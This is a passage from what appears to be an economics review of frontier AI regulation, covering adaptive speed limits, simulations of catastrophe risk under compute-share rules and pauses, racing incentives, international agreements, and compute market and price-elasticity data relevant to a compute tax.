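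A later version, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2025), replaces the fixed limit with one that changes as new information arrives. According to its abstract, this rule also outperforms other robust rules of a regular kind however the developer learns, and is the only robust rule that works when a regulator cannot commit to a rule in advance. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea to a developer that learns both by developing the technology and by waiting. The best rule in this case is an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling for each period that changes with the regulator's evidence. The regulator sets the ceiling at the point where it would stop if it controlled development and had only its own information, and the developer may go up to that point without paying anything.

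Their theorem holds under these conditions:

- The technology is either good or bad, and more development helps society if it is good and harms it if it is bad.
- Nobody can undo development.
- The developer knows at least as much as the regulator.
- Compared with society, the developer gives more weight to large gains or less to large losses.

A fixed limit is enough if the regulator's own evidence never changes. Otherwise, the limit has to adapt. If development also moves in a finite number of steps, the adaptive limit is the only rule that has the best worst-case outcome and that the regulator would still want to keep at every later stage.

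In the example, suppose the technology is used for two years and the regulator will learn after the first whether it is safe. The best first-year limit falls from 15 units to 5, because anything built in the first year is permanent. The regulator then removes the limit if the technology is safe and freezes development at 5 units if it is not. If the danger can be detected only at 8 units, the first-year limit should be 8, because the regulator would learn nothing at 5. The same rule can therefore match Acemoglu and Lensman's advice or Gans's, depending on how people learn about the danger. In the 2026 paper, the result also holds if the technology becomes safer over time, for instance through safety research.

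For regulation in general, the 2026 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* finds that a regulator who wants a rule robust to its own uncertainty should limit quantity, even if it could use any schedule of payments.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee holds whatever the developer knows and wants, but it doesn't protect against mistakes about how likely the technology is to be dangerous. If the technology's chance of being safe is actually 50% and nobody learns more, the limit of 15 units produces an expected loss of $11 billion instead of a gain of $4.5 billion. The theorem establishes what form the rule should take, but not where a regulator should set the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because people have learned a great deal from continued scaling and it hasn't caused significant harm.

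### What the models agree on and leave out

All these models are evidence against relying on a flat compute tax alone. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer tests and approval, Jensen and colleagues prefer payments tied to audits, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prefer a limit. Whenever people can learn about the danger, the best rule changes with the evidence. A tax rate or limit that only new legislation can change would therefore be a poor choice, but a regulator free to change it needs enough expertise to judge the evidence.

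None of the models combines a race with private knowledge of the danger. Jensen and colleagues model rival developers that know everything about one another, while Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single developer with private knowledge. A developer in a race might continue after discovering something alarming, because stopping would let a rival win. The case for leaving development untaxed below the limit assumes that the developer would stop. Competition may also make it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from firms, as in a model by Callander and Li (2024) that Guerreiro and colleagues cite.

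The models also don't estimate how dangerous frontier development is, although *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) simulates pacing rules for a single laboratory. They leave out the market for scarce chips, developers that move abroad to escape the rule, and improvements in algorithms. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the level of development could be measured by the number of operations used in training. But if algorithms became twice as efficient, a compute limit meant to stop development at 15 units would allow 30, the point at which society's expected gain in the example falls to zero.

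## Simulated limits on the speed of frontier laboratories

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies several of these missing pieces in four working papers from late 2026. In all four, he simulates a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them, to see how limits on speed would change the chance of losing control of AI. The main inputs are judgments rather than estimates. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, made them for a worked example in August 2026, and they include a 75% probability of catastrophe if developers go at full speed. Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and that he checked the output himself.

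### The common model

The simulated period begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. A developer's compute doubles every six months. A developer going at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

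Capability advances at a speed of

φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the developer's compute and x is the share used for capability research. The square root means that four times as much compute only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because stronger models are better researchers. Progress is therefore slow at first, and the developer covers the second half of the capability range in about the last three months.

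Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F, and it lasts as long as the model exists. The second is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Adding 0.69 to S halves both terms. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

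Gan chooses a value for safety research that fits another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a government cap on each company's risk, with outside assessors, would cut the probability to about 40%. He makes his own assumption that the cap is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. He also cites much lower estimates of the danger, including a forecasting group's 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

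In the model, safety knowledge grows with the share of compute that goes to safety rather than the amount, and half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute. This favours limits on compute, because halving a developer's total compute would slow its capability research but not its safety research. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, less compute could make a developer less safe.

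### A ceiling on danger or fixed shares of compute

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares several rules for a single developer. A hazard ceiling caps the monthly chance of catastrophe, and the developer slows down as much as needed to stay under the cap. A rule on compute shares might instead assign 7.7% of compute to capability research, 25% to safety, and the rest to customers.

Under fixed shares, each level of capability arrives on the same date however well safety research works, because the formula for speed does not contain S, but the danger at that date varies. A ceiling keeps the danger fixed, so the dates depend on how productive safety research is. Gan sets both rules to cause a 12-month delay at the productivity he assumes. If safety research is half as productive, the ceiling causes a 25-month delay, and if it is a quarter as productive, a 52-month delay.

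Gan likens this to Weitzman's contrast between prices and quantities, since each rule fixes one outcome and lets another vary with the uncertainty. But both rules are limits rather than taxes, one on danger and the other on how developers use compute, and neither depends on what compute is worth to a developer. The uncertainty also differs from Weitzman's because it concerns how well safety research works. Gan's comparison therefore helps a government decide what to limit, but not whether to use a limit or a tax.

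Gan's simulations give some support to limiting compute shares rather than imposing a ceiling. Gan tested the rules under ten versions of how safety research might work. Fixed shares lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the ceiling's effect ranged from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24. A ceiling can raise the total danger because it slows developers mainly near the end, when their models are already dangerous, and so keeps those models around for longer. It also requires assessors who can measure the hazard, while fixed shares require a reliable record of what the chips were doing.

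### Promising both safety and speed

A government may want to promise both low danger and a short delay, because a foreign rival could overtake a developer that waits too long. Gan combines a ceiling of about 4.9% a month, for three companies combined, with a requirement that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the danger of merely having the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12). If safety research were only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the 17 months would become 30, leaving no compute for development. If it were any less productive, no rule could both keep the danger under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

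He also describes a plan that does keep them. The developer first spends 12 months using all its compute for safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the other seven-eighths for more safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan leaves the question open.

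At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years because services grow so much later on. If a regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of initial safety work would be enough to keep the risk at 8%, and the loss would fall to 4.1%. Better measurements of what safety research achieves could therefore reduce customers' losses by about two-thirds.

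If the hazard stayed at its ceiling of 4.9% a month for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, about the same as at full speed. The plan does better because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time. It also relies on early safety knowledge protecting much stronger models later. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes.

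The best time to pause depends on the same question. In Gan's baseline, a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety works best at the very beginning, where it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. felipecalerof argued that preparation is most useful when models are close to the dangerous level, but in Gan's simulations waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost. The best time to start is then just after month 9, but waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%.

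### When slower development adds risk

If safety research achieves nothing, S stays at zero and the total hazard is

H = ∫ h(F)/speed dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

The first part grows with the time spent at each level of capability, while the second depends only on how far capability advances. Suppose having a certain model adds 2% to the total hazard each month, and the step to the next model adds 5% once. Taking the step after one month adds 7% in all. Waiting a second month raises this to 9%, because the delay adds another 2% and does not reduce the 5% from the step.

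In the simulation, fixing the shares at 7.7% and 25% lengthens development from 18 to 30 months. When safety research achieves nothing, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, to about 80%. Requiring developers to do their research with models 21 months out of date raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule causes most of its delay near the end.

Even in this case, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer later moves faster through the most dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause is the opposite of the usual worry about an overhang, and it depends on Gan's assumption that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. If one large jump is more dangerous than several small steps to the same level, the benefit may disappear.

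A compute tax would slow development without directing any compute to safety. In this model, it would help only if people learned enough about safety in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure.

### Why developers race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three developers. Each chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps it throughout, with safety's share fixed at 5%. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. They compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A developer one year ahead of both rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

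A developer accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by enough. For a racing developer, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the chance of winning. With Gan's numbers, this is about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points and each developer's disregard for the harm to the other two for 0.5 points. The contest accounts for the remaining 7.5. A common rule that slows all three equally leaves their chances of winning unchanged, so it has to clear only the 0.25%.

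| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of development (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the harm to the others | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest, but each ignores the harm to the others | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The contest's contribution depends on which cause Gan removes first. Ending the contest while developers still ignore the harm to one another closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. Ending it after they start counting that harm closes only 39%, and the average is 65%. The two causes strengthen each other because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives winning three times as much relative weight. If the full-speed probability is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average contribution falls to 44%.

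Gan assumed that racing developers use half their compute for capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so these figures do not predict that developers will race. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, no value of κ produces that result, because impatience and ignored harm alone push developers past 50%. The survey medians of 5% to 10% fall in this range. The common rule maximises the combined value of the three developers and leaves out their customers and everyone else, so it is not the best rule for society.

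The race speeds up as the number of developers grows. In the simulation, two developers use 11% of their compute for capability research and have a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four or five use the maximum of 95% and have an 81% probability. Each newcomer is another rival to beat, and each developer takes a smaller share of the hazard into account. For these figures, Gan assumes that newcomers do not add to the industry's hazard unless developers speed up. If every newcomer adds its own hazard, developers may use a smaller share of their compute for research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

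Newcomers in this model also bring their own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, instead divides a fixed pool of resources among firms. According to Gan, they find that a larger share of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms. Their model is closer to a compute cap, where the total is fixed and the government decides how many developers share the permits. It suggests that spreading permits widely could raise the danger even if the cap stays the same.

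In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that advance towards a rising safety threshold. According to Gan's summary, the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In Gan's model, developers keep racing at 75% risk, but they choose one research share at the start and cannot slow down in response to each other. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms struggle more to sustain a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities, which is a problem for any limit that depends on developers' own reports.

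In Gan's simulation, one developer achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others cut the share of compute they spend on research only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%. Rules that cover only safety work don't stop the race either. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Even if such audits raised the share of compute every developer spends on safety to 25%, racing developers in the simulation would put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 54%. With the same safety share, a common rule on research would lower it to 4%.

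### A tax that corrects only the externality

Gan does not model a tax, but the second row of the table suggests that a tax charging developers only for the harm they cause each other would lengthen the race from 18 months to about 37 and still leave a 33% probability of catastrophe. To match the common rule, the tax would also have to offset what developers gain by taking the prize from a rival. This is why racing raised the best tax above the marginal harm in the earlier market example.

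A tax on the harm to everyone would be much larger. Under Gan's formula, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if each had to count a catastrophe as costing 33 times its own stake, or 11 times the three developers' combined stakes. If each developer is worth $1 trillion and the catastrophe costs the rest of the world $50 trillion, a tax on the full expected harm would be more than enough to slow them to that pace. But the best pace for society would then be even slower, and the contest would keep developers moving somewhat faster than that.

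A harder problem for a tax is that nobody has measured κ, which is how strongly these developers react to incentives. If κ is half of what Gan assumes, they use 8% of their compute for capability research and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as high, they use 95% and the risk is 81%. A regulator would need to know κ to set a tax, while a limit on the research share holds whatever κ is. Weitzman's formula favours quantities for the same reason when b is small.

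### Whose compute should go to safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether more compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers cuts their services immediately but does not delay new models. Taking it from capability research maintains current services but delays better models. That delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models.

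Gan compares the two by how much hazard each removes for a given loss of services. Taking a unit of compute from capability research removes 25% more hazard. But the delay may deprive customers of more services, depending on what happens to research compute once development is complete.

| Where the extra safety compute comes from | Reduction in H per unit of lost services |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
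| Capability research, if customers can later use all the compute it frees | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of compute after development. Above that share, the compute should come from customers. The better source also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. Gan cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

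If customers gave up about two months' worth of services, the safety share could rise from 5% to nearly 15%. Doing more of this safety work early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous case. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. Cutting research becomes more favourable when the sacrifice is larger, because customers value each unit of compute more the less they have left.

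A single tax on all compute would apply equally to safety, research and customer use, so each developer would decide what to cut. A developer in a race is unlikely to cut capability research. In Gan's baseline, however, the safety share of compute should nearly triple, while the customer share falls and the research share stays the same. To achieve this, a regulator would need to charge a different rate for each use, and perhaps subsidize safety.

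Charging different rates for compute used in safety research and capability research would again raise the problem of telling the two apart, especially since some safety research also advances capability. Cloud companies can at least distinguish training from serving customers, according to research that Gan cites. A uniform tax might avoid part of this problem if the revenue were spent on safety research outside the companies. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund safety research.

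### International limits while compute grows

All these rules assume that one government can control every frontier developer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country six months behind the first. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

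A limit in the leading country alone can make the world less safe. In the simulation, a hazard ceiling there lowers the risk from its own developers from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, so the follower catches up while both have very dangerous models. Fixing research at 5% and safety at 25% spreads the delay over the whole period and lowers the global risk to 41%.

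A joint pause on capability research avoids this, but it weakens over time because both countries keep installing chips. A follower that secretly resumes research at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. One that resumes after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and respond.

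Shorter response times require more inspection to deter cheating, and inspection costs both countries money. With invented values for what each country gains from cooperating, Gan finds that the agreement can last until the follower would need less than 6.9 months to catch up, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of inspection moves the end to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause between the United States and China, would last five years.

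The time to catch up shrinks because chips accumulate. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. If the countries also froze the amount of installed compute, the time to catch up would not shrink in this model. A tax that slowed chip purchases would only delay the problem. To last, an international limit on training therefore also needs a limit on chips, and enforcing that limit requires inspectors who can find hidden data centres.

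Gan's dates depend heavily on how dangerous a race would be. When he replaces the invented risks with those from his simulation, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader's threat to resume is not believable. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the full-speed probability is 25%, the countries have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

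The benefit of a pause also depends on when the danger ends. In the main case, Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes development, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. Under this assumption, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the global risk from 80% to 7%. If the follower remains dangerous until it completes its own development, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%.

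## Market data on who holds compute and how buyers respond to price

Gan's simulations assume that a frontier developer's compute keeps doubling every six months. A tax can slow this growth only if it raises the price developers pay and they buy less as a result. Market data from 2025 and 2026 show fairly well who holds compute and how scarce it is, but the evidence on how developers respond to price is much weaker.

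### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

The early stages of the supply chain have the fewest companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and those designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026).

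The best figures on ownership come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates them from company accounts, analysts' reports and data on large data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. A Google chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second therefore counts as 2.3. By this measure, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022.

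The companies that own compute are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google and Meta use much of their own for advertising and search, and Google also uses its compute to serve cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

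| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the compute in operation, and Epoch thinks their share was probably less than half.

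A tax on every AI chip would therefore also fall heavily on companies that are not building frontier models. A cap on the world's total compute might not stop the leading developers from growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together use 15% to 20% of the total, so even if it stopped growing tomorrow, they could in principle quadruple their compute by outbidding other users, which is about as much as OpenAI has been adding each year. A cap has to apply directly to frontier developers to restrain them quickly.

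Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examine whether the market for models could tip, meaning that one company's lead grows until rivals cannot catch up. Economic Policy's summary of their study, *AI monopolies*, explains that the cost of compute and the amount of data needed for training may leave very few companies at the frontier. Developers also have growing reasons to merge with chip makers and with companies that sell AI products to consumers.

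So far, the AI developer with the largest market share has changed often. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms buy access to many companies' models, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed ten months earlier. A developer that cut its research because of a tax could quickly lose customers, which is a reason to expect developers to keep spending on research despite a tax.

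### Whether sellers would absorb a tax

When chips are scarce, competing sellers can absorb a tax without selling less, as the earlier fixed-capacity example showed. Chips were probably scarce in 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, whereas buyers usually get about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that cloud GPUs are sold out, as the investor Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI*.

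The 30% price rise gives a rough idea of how much tax sellers could absorb. If the old price covered the cost of building and running a data centre, and costs have not changed since, about 23% of the new price is scarcity rent (0.30 divided by 1.30). Cloud companies could pay up to that share in tax and still find it worthwhile to build. They would keep running their existing chips at a much higher tax, because they have already paid for the chips and need only cover electricity and other running costs. A moderate tax would therefore raise money but do little to reduce compute in its first year.

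Profit margins are less informative. Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 gives a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of about 75%. Some of that pays for research, and some may come from market power instead of scarcity, so a large margin doesn't guarantee that Nvidia would absorb a tax.

Whose profits a compute tax reduces depends on which input is in short supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit, and data centres need large amounts of power. If memory is the main bottleneck, memory makers can raise their prices and collect much of the economic rent, and a tax on cloud rental would eventually reduce what they can charge. If power is the main bottleneck, the economic rent goes to whoever already has a site with a grid connection, and a shortage of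 chips would matter less.

These shortages give companies a reason to build. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. The largest cloud and internet companies have been increasing their own spending on these by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. A tax paid out of those profits would leave them less to invest, which could slow growth in later years.

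### Estimates of the response to price

Economists measure how buyers respond to price with an elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the price halves use. The available estimates for the tokens that AI companies sell range from almost zero to slightly more than 1.

The lowest estimate of price elasticity comes from *State of AI* (2026), which compares the price of each model on OpenRouter with its total use. Models priced 10% lower are used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of about 0.06. This is weak evidence of what would happen if a given model's price changed, because better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, which hides much of the effect of price.

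Demirer and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing providers that sell access to the same model. Anyone can run an open model, so its price varies between providers while its quality stays much the same. Each of their 32,539 observations is the number of tokens one provider sold of one model on one day. A simple comparison across models gives an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing providers of the same model gives 1.08, or 1.11 after allowing for lasting differences between those providers.

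Even the best of these estimates mostly measures customers switching between providers. A customer who leaves one provider because of its price can buy the same model from another, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically, which may make customers seem more sensitive to price than they are.

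OpenAI discounted two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and use of Luna to 13.8 times. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers. A tax on all compute would raise every developer's costs, so customers would have far less reason to switch developers.

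There are other reasons not to apply these figures to frontier research. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running models, and the elasticity of 1.11 covers only open models. The elasticity also measures changes over days, whereas a company may take months to redesign a product when AI prices change. Most importantly, customers buy tokens for immediate tasks, while developers buy research compute hoping to profit from a future model. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and token prices affect that half only indirectly.

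A developer's budget may be a better starting point. OpenAI's president has testified that the company will spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that amount were fixed, doubling the price of compute would halve what OpenAI could buy, which is an elasticity of 1. If investors provided more money to keep the company competitive, the elasticity would be lower. If they decided that larger models were no longer worth the cost, it would be higher. The rise in rental prices isn't enough to determine the elasticity, because developers' demand was growing at the same time.

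### How long a tax would delay frontier compute

Suppose frontier compute grows fivefold each year, and a tax doubles its price and halves its use. The industry then has to make up a factor of two, which at this rate of growth takes

12 × ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 5.2 months.

With the tax, every level of compute arrives about five months later. If the elasticity is ε and compute grows by a factor of G each year, doubling the price causes a delay of 12 × ε × ln 2 / ln G months.

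Fivefold growth a year is at the top of the range Epoch AI gives for the largest training runs. The table also shows the delay if compute grows about fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total has, or 3.3-fold, as *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* reports for the world's total.

| Elasticity | Fall in use when the price doubles | Delay at fivefold growth (months) | Delay at fourfold growth (months) | Delay at 3.3-fold growth (months) |
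|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 4% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 10.3 | 12.0 | 13.9 |

The delay depends much more on the elasticity than on the growth rate. With fivefold annual growth, the token estimates of elasticity alone, which run from 0.06 to 1.11, give delays from about nine days to nearly six months. Growth would matter more if it slowed sharply. Epoch expects that within a few years the leading developers could run out of other users' compute to take over, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world makes chips. If frontier compute only doubled each year, halving its use would cause a 12-month delay.

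Doubling the price developers pay in the long run would also take a very large tax, about 123% of today's price if sellers can absorb 23% of that price.

A tax of this kind causes a one-time delay, because compute keeps growing fivefold a year from a lower starting point. A quota that halved compute once would have the same effect. But a quota that limits the growth rate causes a delay that keeps getting longer. The next table compares the tax with a rule that lets frontier compute at most double each year from today's level.

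| Compute relative to today | Months with no rule | Months with a tax that halves use | Months if compute may only double each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 | 17 | 28 |
| 25 times | 24 | 29 | 56 |
| 125 times | 36 | 41 | 84 |

A tax could also hold growth to a doubling each year, but it would have to keep rising. With an elasticity of 1, the price developers pay would have to rise 2.5-fold every year, to almost 16 times its starting level after three years. If the regulator set the tax on that assumption and the elasticity was 0.5, compute would grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of doubling.

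Under the quota, the same mistake would raise the cost to developers. If permits were tradable and the elasticity was 0.5, the full price of compute, including the permit, would have to rise more than sixfold a year to keep demand within the limit, reaching over 200 times its starting level after three years. The quota would still limit compute as planned, but developers would give up far more valuable uses than the regulator expected, and the pressure to evade or repeal the rule would be intense.

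These calculations assume that algorithms do not improve and that the tax changes in proportion to the price of compute. A tax of a fixed number of dollars per operation would raise the price by a larger percentage as chips became cheaper. If chips gave 30% more computing per dollar each year, a tax that at first doubled the price would raise it to 2.7 times the untaxed price after two years. With an elasticity of 1 and fivefold growth, the delay would lengthen from five months to about seven.

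### Suppliers as tax collectors and enforcers

A government can collect a tax from a few sellers more easily than from thousands of users. Epoch AI notes from Nvidia's disclosures that the company's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. A tax on chip sales could therefore start with a handful of companies' accounts. However, Nvidia often delivers to server assemblers, so its records may not show where a chip ends up. This doesn't prevent a sales tax, but a quota on each owner would require tracking the chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips for this purpose.

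The tax would also need a unit that applies consistently to different chips. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designs itself, and the price it pays a supplier for them is not comparable to the price of a finished Nvidia chip. A percentage of the sale price could therefore charge Google less for the same computing power. A charge per H100-equivalent would avoid this, but peak speed is an imperfect guide to how much useful work a chip does, so buyers would have a reason to choose chips that perform unusually well for their rated peak speed.

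Cloud companies can measure use over time more easily than chip makers can. They already bill customers for it, so they know who is renting, how many chips each customer has and for how long. They could add a tax to the bill or refuse to rent more once a developer reached its quota. They can usually tell whether a developer is training a model or running one for its customers, but not whether its research is on safety or capabilities. They generally can't see a customer's data or code. Sastry and colleagues warn that closer monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

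No single cloud company sees all the compute a large developer uses. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, and could stay below a reporting threshold at each of them while using far more in total. A regulator would have to combine their reports, and could check the total against other evidence. Epoch AI, for example, estimated OpenAI's compute first from the electrical capacity of its data centres, then from its reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and got broadly similar answers.

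A quota on developers would also need a rule for the compute that cloud companies use to offer developers' models through their own services. Counting the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models might add about 25% to OpenAI's total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI did not pay for this compute until 2026, whereas Anthropic pays for the equivalent capacity at its cloud partners. If a quota excluded such compute, a developer could move customers to a cloud company's service and use the compute this freed for research.

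Suppliers in one country can't enforce a worldwide limit. The five largest owners of compute are American, but the remaining 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and others. American companies also build data centres abroad. Epoch's figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which would not appear in a seller's records either.

The largest cloud companies also have a conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models while renting compute to OpenAI, Anthropic or both. If they enforced a quota, they could learn about a rival's plans and apply the rules more strictly to it than to their own researchers. They might also be too lenient with large developers, which are valuable customers and sometimes investments. Amazon, for example, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

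A company's use of its own chips is the hardest to check, because no customer has a separate set of bills. The upper end of Epoch's estimated range for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the lower end, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company. A regulator would need direct access to Google's internal records to apply the same quota to DeepMind as to OpenAI. Sastry and colleagues also discuss multiparty control, under which several parties would have to agree before a very large training run could start, so that no company could approve its own.

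## Measurements of how closely compute tracks danger

Even if inspectors could count every operation, a tax or cap would apply to compute, while the harm comes from what models can do and how people use them. Researchers have measured fairly well how training compute relates to test scores, but they have barely measured how test scores relate to harm.

### Training compute and capability

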